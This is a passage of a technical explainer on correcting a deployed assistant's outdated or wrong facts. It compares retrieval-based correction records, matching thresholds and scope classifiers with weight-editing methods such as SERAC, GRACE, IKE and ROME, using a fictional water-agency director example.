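# Correcting a deployed language model's factual errors by retrieval instead of changing its weights

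## Three ways to correct a fact in a deployed assistant

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to hold conversations and answer questions. Some of their factual answers are wrong. When an assistant keeps giving the same wrong answer, its operator (the company or institution that runs it) has to correct that fact without changing anything else.

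Suppose an assistant names Ana Chen as the director of a water agency. Chen used to hold the post, but Luis Ruiz took over in March 2026, and the operator wants the assistant to name Ruiz. The agency and both people are fictional.

### Weights and context

An assistant's answer can draw on the model's weights and on its context. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is everything the model reads when it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any texts that other software fetched. Chen's name comes from the weights, because the training texts date from Chen's time in office.

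A correction can go into the model's weights or its context, and the two may then disagree. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore context that conflicts with the knowledge in their weights. For example, in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers gave Meta's Llama 4 Scout a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain and told it to use only the data supplied. The model wrote 1620, the true date. The weights were right in this case, but a genuine correction in the context has to overcome the same tendency, and it often does. In *KScope* (2025), supporting context raised the share of consistently correct answers for every model and dataset tested, although it also made a few small models guess more, including Qwen-3B on biomedical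 questions.

A weight edit, or knowledge edit, is a targeted change to a model's parameters, meant to change one or a few facts. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, demonstrated one on BART, a small language model whose answer for the capital of Namibia was "Namibia". The edit changed the answer to "Windhoek".

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples or documents that contain the right facts. Zhang, Yao and colleagues warn in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) that it takes a lot of computation and can damage what the model learned before. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that a fact added to the weights also has to compete with what was already there. The model may also learn the fact in only one direction. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Luis Ruiz is the director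 of the water agency" will not automatically name Ruiz when a user asks who the director is.

Correcting a fact by retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. The operator writes a correction record, a stored entry that states the right fact, and gives it a key that the software uses to find it. When a relevant question arrives, the software looks up the record and places it in the context. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches texts related to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The operator can read, date or delete the record, none of which is easy with a fact spread over billions of weights. The drawbacks, according to Zhang and colleagues, are poor search results, irrelevant material that misleads the model, and little control over exactly which piece of information changes.

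Researchers use different names for these methods. Zhang and colleagues count stores of corrections as a kind of knowledge editing, whereas De Cao and colleagues used the term only for changes to parameters. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines hybrid systems that turn each retrieved text into a small weight update and apply it when the question comes in.

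### Three kinds of error

Chen's name is an outdated answer. Other wrong answers have other origins, and the origin affects what a correction has to overcome.

Some claims were never true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that large collections of training text contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated the misinformation, both before and after the charity published its checks. Publishing a correction is therefore not enough to stop models from repeating a false claim. An operator can at least replace such a claim outright, since there is no period for which it was right.

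An outdated claim is one that used to be true. Each model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data stop or become too thin to rely on. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page from September 2026, lists January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5 and February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so neither could have learned of a change of director in March 2026 from training. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff of June 2026, so it could have seen three months of texts about Ruiz, but perhaps years of texts about Chen. Anthropic tells users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its models may not have accurate information about events after their cutoffs. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found that they sometimes presented outdated information as current.

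Outdated facts are awkward to correct for two reasons. First, the old answer is still true of the past, so a record has to include a date and cannot just replace one name with another. Second, in a 2024 study that Augenstein describes, context changed models' answers less for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change, while an operator would want the opposite.

Models also invent details about which training supplied little or no information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for a co-author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. A model cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's. Their analysis predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first phase of training. They argue that later training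 often fails to fix this because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. A correction record for an invented detail has little to compete with in the weights, but it corrects only that detail, and the model may well invent others.

*HAD* (2025), a classification of such errors, likewise separates statements that contradict established facts from fabrications with no basis in reality. An answer's wording is a poor guide to whether it is wrong, or to which kind of error it contains. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". An operator has to investigate an error's origin in other ways, such as asking the same question several times (as with the birthday) or checking when the answer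 was last true.

### Five test questions

An operator who has installed the correction about Ruiz could try it out with five questions.

| Question | Right answer after the correction | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the director of the water agency? | Luis Ruiz | Reliability |
| Who runs the water agency these days? | Luis Ruiz | Generalisation |
| Where did the agency's director study? | The university Ruiz attended | Multi-hop success |
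| Who was director in 2024? | Ana Chen | Locality |
| Who is the director of the forestry agency? | The same as before | Locality |

Reliability means that the assistant gives the corrected answer to the question in the operator's original wording. Generalisation means that it also does so for other wordings. A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, in this example who the director is and where that person studied. An assistant fails the multi-hop question if it names Ruiz when asked directly who the director is, but gives Chen's university when asked where the director studied.

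Locality is the requirement that answers outside the correction's scope stay as they were. The scope is the set of questions whose answers the correction should change. De Cao and colleagues put the condition this way: the new answer should differ from the old one only if the revised fact has a bearing on the question. In symbols, let A(q) be the assistant's answer to question q before the correction and A′(q) its answer afterwards. Then

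- for every q in the scope, A′(q) should be the right answer given the new fact;
- for every q outside it, A′(q) should equal A(q).

The question about where the director studied is in scope by this definition, even though it names neither Chen nor Ruiz. The question about 2024 is out of scope, but it concerns the same post at the same agency, so it is a harder test of locality than the question about the forestry agency. A correction that simply put Ruiz's name wherever Chen's used to appear would give the right answer about the forestry agency and the wrong one about 2024.

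Zhang and colleagues score the second condition, locality, as the share of unrelated questions on which the model keeps its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. An assistant that named the wrong forestry director before the correction passes if it still names the same person afterwards. This has a practical benefit, because, as De Cao and colleagues observe, the people who run a model may already have analysed and tested its answers at length, and any unplanned change undoes some of that work.

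Published scores need some care because papers label their measures differently. De Cao and colleagues use "reliability" for both changing the target fact and leaving other facts intact, and "consistency" for what most later work calls generalisation. Zhang and colleagues merge reliability and generalisation into "edit success". Their "portability" covers multi-hop questions, questions that use another name for the same person or thing, and questions that reverse the corrected relation.

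### How retrieval works

Retrieval is much older than language models, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) cover it together with RAG in a chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*. Long documents must first be split into passages, or chunks. *SPARC-RAG* (2026), for instance, searches Wikipedia in 100-word passages. A cut in the wrong place can separate Ruiz's name from the sentence that mentions the post. For this reason, *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) checks whether the right answer has survived the splitting before any search is run. A correction record is usually short enough not to need splitting.

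The software then ranks the passages against the question. The classic method is BM25, which compares words. Each passage gets a score, the sum over the words of the question of

log(N / n) × f / (f + k(1 − b + b × L / M))

where N is the number of passages in the collection, n the number that contain the word, f how often the word occurs in this passage, L the passage's length and M the average length. The logarithm makes rare words count for more, so the agency's name matters and "the" hardly does. The fraction grows with each repetition of a word, but by less each time, and the constants k and b set how quickly it levels off and how much long passages lose. According to *ChunkRank* (2026), BM25 remains a strong baseline. Its weakness is vocabulary. A user who asks who "runs" the agency gets no help from the word "director" in the record.

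Embeddings deal with that problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a separate neural network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to compute an embedding for the question and rank all the chunks by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the question's. The cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

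Suppose each text is represented by only two numbers. If the question is (0.8, 0.6) and the correction record is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A canteen menu at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0 against the same question. Real embeddings are longer; *A Systems-Level Analysis* uses a model that produces 384 numbers for each text. A weakness of this method is that the embedding of "Who was director in 2024?" is also likely to be close to that of the record about Ruiz.

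The model receives only the k highest-ranked texts, the top-k. Many systems first retrieve a longer list and then re-rank it with a slower, more exact method. *How Can AI Find My Model?* (2026) retrieves 20 chunks for each question and returns five documents. The system in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), which answers questions about digital models of buildings, runs BM25 and two embedding searches and merges the three rankings. It then re-ranks the best candidates with a cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and a passage together and scores the pair. Re-ranking made little difference in *A Systems-Level Analysis*, where the re-ranker relied on nearly the same similarity signal as the search.

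The last step is insertion, in which the software copies the chosen texts into the context, as numbered blocks in the building system. In the example, the model might receive the operator's instructions, then a line stating that Luis Ruiz has been director since March 2026 and that Ana Chen held the post before him, then perhaps four other passages about the agency, and then the user's question. The model generates its answer from all of this and from its weights, and the procedure doesn't force it to follow the record.

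### A correction has to pass every stage

A retrieved correction can therefore go astray at several points. The system may fail to match the question to the record at all. It may make the match but rank other documents higher, so that the record misses the top-k. Or the record may reach the context while the model still answers from its weights. For the assistant to name Ruiz because of the correction, all three stages have to work:

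P(right answer) = P(matched) × P(retrieved, given matched) × P(used, given retrieved)

This example uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for matching, 0.90 for retrieval and 0.88 for use. Of 1,000 questions within the scope, 950 match the record. The record reaches the context for 855 of those, and the model uses it in about 752. Only about 75% of the answers are therefore correct, even though each stage works at least 88% of the time. The model most likely still tells the other 248 or so users about Ana Chen.

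Each rate is conditional on the stage before it. The 0.90 is a share of the matched questions, so the record reaches the context for 85.5% of all 1,000 questions. Multiplying 0.855 by 0.95 again would count the matching failures twice. Perfect matching would raise the result from 75% to about 79%, and perfect use of retrieved records would raise it to 85.5%. For the question about where the director studied, the result must also be multiplied by the chance that the assistant gets Ruiz's education right.

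Filling in the formula with rates from separate experiments may overestimate how many correct answers users get. Augenstein notes that earlier work mostly studied retrieval and use in isolation. A rate of use measured with the record alone in the context may be too high for an assistant that reads the record among four other passages, two of which still name Chen.

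## How corrections are stored and matched to questions

Software must decide whether a stored correction is relevant to a question before using it. Each design pairs a key with a value. The software compares the key with the incoming question and fetches the value if the two are close enough. It may then add the value to the prompt, pass it to a second model, or use it to replace some of the numbers inside the first model. Researchers developed the main designs between 2021 and 2023 on models such as T5, GPT-3 and GPT-J, which are far weaker than today's assistants. Their scores are therefore out of date, but later tests show the same difficulty with matching corrections to questions.

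### Storing users' feedback

The earliest of these systems stored advice about mistakes. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes FBNet, which was built to fix the output of a model that writes scripts, or ordered lists of steps towards a goal. For the goal of seeing an alligator, the model allowed driving to the zoo and getting in the car in either order. The user's feedback was "Get in a car before driving".

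FBNet stores each faulty script as a key and the feedback on it as the value. When the model writes a new script whose embedding has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or more with that of a stored script, FBNet fetches the stored script's feedback. A second model, a fine-tuned T5-XXL, reads the feedback with the new script and generates a specific repair, such as inserting a step or swapping two, which ordinary code then applies. To generate the repair, the T5 model has to work out where general advice applies in a script that the person who gave the feedback never saw.

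The second model produced exactly the expected repair 38% of the time when given the right feedback by hand, compared with 3.5% with no feedback. On 72 scripts written to resemble earlier ones, the rate was 6.9% without feedback, 16.7% with retrieved feedback and 22.2% with the right feedback, so imperfect matching removed about a third of the possible improvement. These rates are low partly because correct repairs that were worded differently from the expected ones counted as wrong. When the researchers deliberately supplied irrelevant feedback, the rate fell to 3%, slightly lower than with no feedback.

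*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) works without the second model. It stores each question that GPT-3 misunderstood as a key, with the user's clarification as the value. In one example, a user asks what word is similar to "good" and GPT-3 answers "wood", which sounds similar. The user explains that "similar to" means having a similar meaning. When someone later asks what word is similar to "surprised", the software finds the earlier question and adds its clarification to the new one. The prompt also contains a few worked examples of questions with clarifications for GPT-3 to follow. Each answer includes GPT-3's interpretation of the question ("the homophone of good is"), so users can catch a misunderstanding even when they don't know the right answer.

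GPT-3 interpreted 37% of questions about synonyms, homophones, definitions and the like correctly without the memory and 98% with it. Pasting in the most recent feedback, without matching it to the question, gave 80%. Matching was harder for long descriptions of ethical situations, because two cases can involve the same principle but share few words. For these descriptions, the memory raised accuracy from 34.4% to 45.2%, and irrelevant retrieved feedback accounted for 18% of a sample of the remaining misunderstandings.

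MemPrompt assumes that similar questions can share the same feedback, which suits misunderstandings much better than facts. A clarification that "director" means the chief executive applies to both the water agency and the forestry agency, but the name Luis Ruiz is correct for only one of them. Madaan and colleagues also tried factual questions. Whenever GPT-3 was wrong, they stored the question with its true answer, and they placed the eight nearest stored questions and their answers in later prompts. Accuracy rose as the memory filled. But for a question about where Scott Fitzgerald went to college, the nearest entries included the colleges of Otto Frank and Derek Fisher. Such entries can show GPT-3 what kind of answer to give, but they don't include where Fitzgerald studied.

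### SERAC: a classifier decides whether a correction applies

SERAC, described in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), uses a separate trained component to determine whether a question falls within the scope of a stored correction. The stored text, for example "Who is the director of the water agency? Luis Ruiz", is both the key matched against the question and the value retrieved.

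1. The operator adds each correction zᵢ to a list, the edit memory. This step involves no training.
2. When a question x arrives, a scope classifier g estimates, for every stored correction, the probability g(zᵢ, x) that x falls within its scope.
3. The software picks the correction with the highest probability. Call that correction z* and its probability β.
4. If β is below 0.5, or the memory is empty, the original model answers x as though the memory did not exist.
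5. If β is 0.5 or more, a separate small model, the counterfactual model, reads z* and x together and writes the answer. The original model takes no part.

The researchers train the classifier and the small model in advance, on example corrections paired with questions inside and outside their scope. The classifier learns by minimising the average of

−log g(z, x_in) − log(1 − g(z, x_out))

where x_in is a question that correction z should affect and x_out is one that it should not. The loss is small when g is near 1 for the former and near 0 for the latter. The small model learns to give the right answer to x_in after reading z. Neither needs retraining when the operator adds a correction or replaces the original model.

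In the faster version of the classifier, the probability of a match is g(z, x) = exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the embeddings of the correction and the question. A question matches a correction if this probability is at least 0.5, which means that d² is at most ln 2, or d is at most about 0.83. A slower version processes the correction and the question together, like the cross-encoders used for re-ranking.

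Mitchell and colleagues started from an existing set of questions, which tests little more than rewording, and added three harder problems:

- **Hard questions.** A correction about who is prime minister of the UK should also change the answer to "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM". The out-of-scope questions are close in meaning to the correction. For a correction about the type of one warship, the out-of-scope question asks about the type of another. The original model was T5-large, with 770 million parameters.
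- **Fact-checking.** Each correction is a sentence of evidence from a revised Wikipedia page, and the model, BERT-base, has to judge claims in the light of it.
- **Dialogue.** A correction describes an attitude, such as a negative view of bananas, and should alter what a 90-million-parameter chatbot expresses on that topic and no other.

"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" compares SERAC with fine-tuning, two weight-editing methods (MEND and ENN) and a lookup cache, which returns the stored answer when a question produces nearly the same internal activations as the corrected one. A fifth method, retrieve-and-prompt, uses SERAC's classifier but puts the correction in the original model's prompt. In each cell below, the first number is edit success, the share of in-scope questions that get the right new answer. The second is drawdown, the share of out-of-scope answers that change, so lower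 is better. The dialogue scores use related measures based on probabilities, and their drawdown can exceed 1.

| Method | Standard questions | Hard questions | Fact-checking | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.57 / 0.05 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.60 / 0.00 | not applicable |
| Lookup cache | 0.94 / 0.05 | 0.52 / 0.13 | 0.57 / 0.01 | not applicable |
| MEND | 0.82 / 0.19 | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.02 | 0.49 / 2.15 |
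| ENN | 0.79 / 0.35 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 3.55 |
| Retrieve-and-prompt | 0.49 / 0.03 | 0.28 / 0.03 | 0.63 / 0.01 | 0.51 / 0 |
| SERAC | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.91 / 0.03 | 0.88 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0 |

On fact-checking and dialogue, every method except SERAC did about as well as guessing. The lookup cache did almost as well as SERAC on the standard questions but scored only 0.52 on the hard ones, because it can only repeat a stored answer such as "Boris Johnson" and can't use it to work out that the answer to a related question is "false".

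Because SERAC separates deciding whether a correction applies from answering the question, Mitchell and colleagues could measure the errors in each step. Among hard in-scope questions, the small model answered 98.7% correctly when given the right correction, but the classifier recognised only 85.5% as in scope. In fact-checking, the classifier correctly rejected 99.3% of the easy out-of-scope claims but only 70.6% of those that closely resembled the correction. When similar-looking out-of-scope questions reached the small model by mistake, its answers were almost always wrong, with only 4.2% correct.

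An operator today would probably not copy the fifth step, because a user who asked about the water agency would get a reply from a much smaller model than the one that handled the rest of the conversation. Current systems mostly give the record to the main model, as retrieve-and-prompt did. Retrieve-and-prompt scored poorly because it used a T5 model that had learned to answer questions without any accompanying text, so its scores are a poor guide to modern assistants.

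### IKE: demonstrations in the prompt

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, left both decisions, whether a correction applies and what follows from it, to the main model. Their method, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), places the new fact in the prompt after a series of worked demonstrations. Each demonstration gives some other new fact, a question and the right response. There are three types:

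- **Copy** repeats the wording of the new fact and gives the new answer.
- **Update** asks about the same fact in other words and again gives the new answer.
- **Retain** asks about something else and gives the original answer. After a made-up fact that Messi plays tennis, for example, comes a question about who produced Google, with the answer Larry Page.

IKE uses the key to find demonstrations. Software embeds the new fact together with its old and new answers, finds the most similar facts in a training collection, and orders their demonstrations so that the closest comes last, just before the new fact and the user's question. The tests used 32 demonstrations and included the new fact in the prompt for every question, whether or not it was relevant. They therefore measured how well a model judges which questions the fact applies to, not whether a search would have found the record.

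On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, supplying the new fact without demonstrations worked for 91.0% of reworded questions but preserved only 37.9% of neighbouring facts. Neighbouring facts here are those for which the old answer is still right, as if Ana Chen had left the water agency but still ran the harbour board. Adding demonstrations raised the figures to 95.2% and 77.0%. On OPT-175B, a much larger model, demonstrations raised the share of neighbouring facts preserved from 32.3% to 85.1%. The scoring was lenient because the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the rival answer, and it might have written something else entirely.

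Those gains did not carry over to every later model. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested IKE with eight demonstrations on recent Chinese official statistics, which the models almost never knew beforehand. Llama 3.1 8B gave the corrected figure 99.8% of the time but kept its original answer on only 11.2% of unrelated comprehension questions. The smaller Qwen2.5 3B kept 82.4% of them, so size alone does not determine whether a model can ignore an irrelevant correction.

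*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reliability, generalisation and locality as competing demands on the same prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) aims to achieve IKE's effect with a much shorter prompt.

### Corrections stored as vectors

Some systems retrieve corrections from a memory that contains no readable text. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which adds a table to one layer of a model. Each table entry has a key and a value. The key is the list of numbers that the previous layer produced for the question the model got wrong. The value is another list of numbers, which brief training adjusts until the model gives the right answer. Each key also has a radius. If a new question produces numbers within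 the radius of the nearest key, that key's value replaces the layer's normal output. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

GRACE adjusts the radii as corrections accumulate. If a new correction is close to an existing one with the same answer, GRACE widens the existing radius to cover both. If the answers differ, it sets both radii to half the distance between the keys. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that a larger starting radius makes a correction apply to more wordings but also interfere with more unrelated inputs. In their test on a 60-million-parameter T5 model, GRACE stored 1,000 corrections in 137 keys, and the model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions.

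Later results are much less favourable. *Enhance Lifelong Model Editing with Continuous Data-Adapter Association* (2024) criticises key-value methods of this type for poor robustness. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tested GRACE on GPT-J, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B with the CounterFact questions. Edit success was zero on all three models, while locality was perfect, since a correction that is never applied leaves other answers unchanged. Singh attributes the failure to the radius, which rarely covers a reworded question. That can't be the whole explanation, because edit success was zero even on the original wording, which should match its own key. The implementation or the scoring probably contributed.

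RECIPE (2024), as Tang and colleagues describe it, converts each correction into a learned prompt, a few vectors that go in front of the user's text and do not correspond to ordinary words. MEMOIR (2025) stores corrections in an added block of parameters and switches the block off when a question's match score falls below a threshold. Both methods need access to the model's internals, and an operator cannot check a correction by reading it.

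### Four forms of record

Most operators will store text, and they have to choose its form. The correction about the director could take any of these four.

| Form | Example | What it makes easy to find | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | "Who is the director of the water agency? Luis Ruiz." | Questions worded much like the stored one | Usually the date, and questions that start from Ruiz |
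| Single claim | "Luis Ruiz has been director of the water agency since March 2026; Ana Chen held the post before." | Questions about the post, about Ruiz or about Chen | Some closeness to any one question |
| Triple (subject, relation, object) | (water agency, director, Luis Ruiz) | Exact lookups, and older entries with the same subject and relation | Dates and conditions, unless the store adds fields for them |
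| Full passage | The agency's press release about the appointment | Questions about the circumstances, such as Ruiz's background | Focus, because one embedding has to represent many facts |

Triples are the easiest form to maintain. If the store already contains (water agency, director, Ana Chen), software can detect a conflicting entry that names a different director by comparing the fields. Some systems keep the triples in a ledger, with validity dates attached to each. But users ask questions in sentences, so software has to translate "who runs" into "director" before an exact lookup can succeed.

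Storing one fact in several forms helps a model answer questions about it. KEDAS, a system built by Tang and colleagues, stores each correction as a question and answer, as a statement, and as a statement with alternative names (such as MSFT for Microsoft). Without the extra forms, Llama 3.1 8B's success on the corrected statistics fell from 99.8% to 96.5%. The drop was larger, from 81.2% to 71.0%, on questions that required combining two corrected figures, which were worded less like the stored record.

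Singh compared the same facts supplied as clean triples, as passages and as evidence extracted from passages. With the best available answering method, accuracy on CounterFact was 100% from triples, 90.4% from passages and 84.0% from extracted evidence. On WikiUpdate it was 99.6%, 42.8% and 48.0%. Finding the record was not the main difficulty, since in a related test the search fetched the right entry 98.6% of the time for both passages and extracted evidence, yet accuracy was 87.1% with passages and 78.2% with extracted evidence. Singh attributes this difference to extraction errors. Some of the loss on WikiUpdate came from models declining to answer when the evidence was messy, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer.

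An operator can write the correction record by hand as a short statement, which avoids extraction. The text used for matching (the key) can differ from the text retrieved (the value). Several likely questions can serve as keys to one dated claim, which makes questions easy to match while keeping the detail of a statement.

### Strict and loose matching

However corrections are stored, the assistant needs a threshold for how closely a question must match a correction before it applies the correction. A strict threshold leads to missed matches, in which the assistant fails to apply a correction to a question within its scope, while a loose one leads to false matches, in which it applies a correction to a question outside its scope. Adjusting the threshold can reduce one kind of error only at the risk of increasing the other.

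The five questions about the water agency show the difficulty. Suppose the record is the question and answer from the table above, and the system answers from the record whenever a question matches it. The embedding similarity scores below are invented but plausible.

| Question | In scope? | Similarity | Strict threshold (0.90) | Loose threshold (0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the director of the water agency? | Yes | 0.98 | Luis Ruiz (right) | Luis Ruiz (right) |
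| Who runs the water agency these days? | Yes | 0.84 | Ana Chen (wrong) | Luis Ruiz (right) |
| Where did the agency's director study? | Yes | 0.72 | Chen's university (wrong) | Record matches, but contains no university |
| Who was director in 2024? | No | 0.88 | Ana Chen (right) | Luis Ruiz (wrong) |
| Who is the director of the forestry agency? | No | 0.86 | As before (right) | Luis Ruiz (wrong) |

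The strict threshold fails on generalisation and on the multi-hop question. The loose one handles the reworded question but fails both locality tests. A compromise at 0.85 is the worst choice because it misses the reworded question and the one about where the director studied, and still wrongly matches the questions about 2024 and the forestry agency. A threshold can separate the two groups only if every in-scope question scores higher than every out-of-scope one. Here the lowest in-scope score is 0.72 and the highest out-of-scope score is 0.88, so no threshold works. Similarity measures shared topic and wording, and a question about a different year or agency can share more of both with the correction than a question about where the director studied.

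False matches also matter more in use than test scores suggest, because most questions have nothing to do with any given correction. On the hard questions, SERAC's classifier recognised 98.5% of the easy in-scope cases and rejected 99.6% of the easy out-of-scope ones. Suppose those rates held for an assistant that receives a million questions, of which 1,000 concern a stored correction. The classifier would match 985 questions correctly and 3,996 wrongly (0.4% of the other 999,000), so about four out of five matches would be false.

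The harm from a false match depends on how the system uses the matched record. In SERAC, a false match sends the question to the small model, which nearly always gets it wrong. If the record instead goes into the main model's context, the model can still ignore it, and the more reliably it does so, the looser the matching threshold can be. The record's wording can also reduce the harm. A claim that includes a date and Chen's name contains the right answer about 2024, so even a false match could help with that question.

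Comparing the question and the record word by word separates near neighbours better than comparing their embeddings. In Mitchell and colleagues' fact-checking problem, switching a small classifier from comparing embeddings to reading both texts together cut drawdown from 0.247 to 0.074. They suspected that the embeddings handled numbers poorly, since a single embedding may hardly distinguish 105,000 deaths from 111,000. The same weakness would affect dates, including the one in the question about 2024. Reading both texts together is slower, so it suits the re-ranking step.

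### What later tests found about matching

INLAY, the system used in Singh's experiments, stores each fact as a key and a value. The key is an embedding of the question that the fact answers, and the value is the answer's text. A match must pass a similarity threshold. Some configurations also require the best record to beat the runner-up by a margin and the question to concern the same relation as the record, not just the same subject. When a record passes, INLAY raises the probability of each stored word in turn until the model has written out the answer.

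The relation check is meant to stop INLAY from firing on questions such as "Where is the water agency's head office?", which mention the corrected subject but ask something else. In a test of such errors, the check reduced the share of questions on which INLAY fired wrongly from 96.7% to 66.7%, which is still very poor. When Singh switched the check on in a fuller test that also scored the consequences of each correction, the overall score barely changed, rising from 0.225 to 0.228 on GPT-J and from 0.287 to 0.289 on Qwen2.5 7B.

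In another experiment, raising the threshold had even less effect. When Singh raised the required confidence from 0.85 to 0.97, no decisions changed, because the second-stage classifier already gave the wrong records scores above 0.97. The gap between the best record's score and the other records' scores was more informative, since a score of 0.99 means little if four unrelated records score 0.98. In a test with 400 corrections on GPT-2 XL, requiring a gap of up to 0.15 raised locality from 0.57 to 1.0. This check doesn't help an operator who has stored only one correction, because there is no second record to compare.

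Tang and colleagues tested how much rejecting irrelevant records helps. Their system, KEDAS, retrieves eight candidates and passes them through a trained filter. If none passes, the original model answers. Otherwise, up to three go to a version of the model fine-tuned to use corrections. With the filter, Llama 3.1 8B kept all of its original answers to unrelated comprehension questions. Without it, the model kept only 11.4% on one dataset and 8.4% on the other, while success on the corrected facts did not fall. At least part of this loss came from sending unrelated questions to the fine-tuned version, so an assistant that only received an extra line of text might keep more of its original answers.

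The filter had trouble with questions more closely related to the corrections. On a measure of temporal locality, KEDAS scored 100% for national statistics but only 62.5% for company accounts. The researchers suggest that the filter generalised badly in some cases, and they warn that the whole system depends on it. They also trained the filter on the same kind of data they tested it on, which an operator with assorted corrections could not do.

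Many published results reveal little about rejection. Singh took 1,689 questions from three widely used collections and tried all three actions on each one: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from the retrieved evidence, or ignoring the memory. Ignoring the memory was never the only action that worked. Choosing the best action for each question therefore scored 78.74%, the same as a fixed rule that always used the memory. This happened because every question was about a corrected fact, so the answer in the model's weights was wrong by design.

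To confirm this, Singh removed the relevant record for half of the questions. Ignoring the memory then became the only successful action for 52 of them, and a perfect chooser gained 4.2 percentage points over the fixed rule. Singh acknowledges that deleting records is an artificial way to create out-of-scope questions, and the gain is weak evidence about the traffic a real assistant would see. The criticism applies to claims that a matching method is good because accuracy on corrected facts went up. It does not apply to every score from these collections, since CounterFact also includes neighbouring facts, and IKE's locality figures depend on them.

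Operators should therefore test with questions like the one about 2024 and the one about the forestry agency, as often as they come up in real use. The newest models in these experiments, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, are small and about two years old. A stronger model might well judge scope better as the filter, but it could only accept or reject records that the search had found.

### When the assistant never searches

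Every memory described so far checks each question automatically. In an assistant where search is optional, the model decides whether to search, so a correction can fail before any matching takes place, even if the record is perfect and the threshold is well chosen. For example, when a user asks who directs the water agency, the model may answer "Ana Chen" without searching because it saw that name many times in training.

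A model is most likely to skip searching for a correction when it most needs one. An outdated fact can produce as much confidence as a current one, and most of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues examined contained no hedge. Searching only when unsure is therefore a sensible way to save time, but it can miss these errors. A model that notices that the holder of a post can change, or that months have passed since its knowledge cutoff, has a reason to search even when it readily recalls a name.

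The decision to search adds a factor to the earlier calculation:

P(matched) = P(searched) × P(matched, given searched)

At the earlier illustrative rates, a system that always searched answered about 752 of 1,000 in-scope questions correctly. If the model searches for only 60% of them, with the other rates unchanged, the number drops to about 451. Improving the records or the ranking cannot raise it above 600.

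The remedy is to have software check the correction memory before every answer, instead of letting the model decide whether to check. This adds little time when the memory is small. With ten corrections stored and the faster classifier, SERAC took 92 milliseconds for an out-of-scope question, compared with 87 for the original model alone. With the slower classifier, in fact-checking, the time rose from 7 to 19 milliseconds. An operator can run this short check every time and still keep the full document search optional.

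A model that does search may also include the error in its query. If it wrongly believes that Ana Chen is the agency's director, it might look up where the director studied by searching for "Ana Chen education". A record keyed only to the agency and the post could match that query poorly, and the search would return accurate pages about the wrong person. Adding Chen's name as another key catches such queries but also produces more false matches when users ask about Chen for other reasons.

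## Retrieval, weight edits and fine-tuning compared on the same facts

After a weight edit or fine-tuning, the model produces the new answer without any matching or lookup. Both methods therefore avoid the threshold problem, provided that they change the right fact and little else. Since 2025, several studies have compared them with retrieval on the same facts, mostly using open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

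### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

The best-known weight-editing methods are ROME (2022) and its successor MEMIT. Both change a model's feed-forward layers, which process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a layer as a memory made of two matrices. The first matrix outputs a key, and the second turns it into a value, a list of numbers that carries information about the subject.

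Suppose the operator wants the model to complete "The water agency's director is" with "Luis Ruiz". ROME takes three steps:

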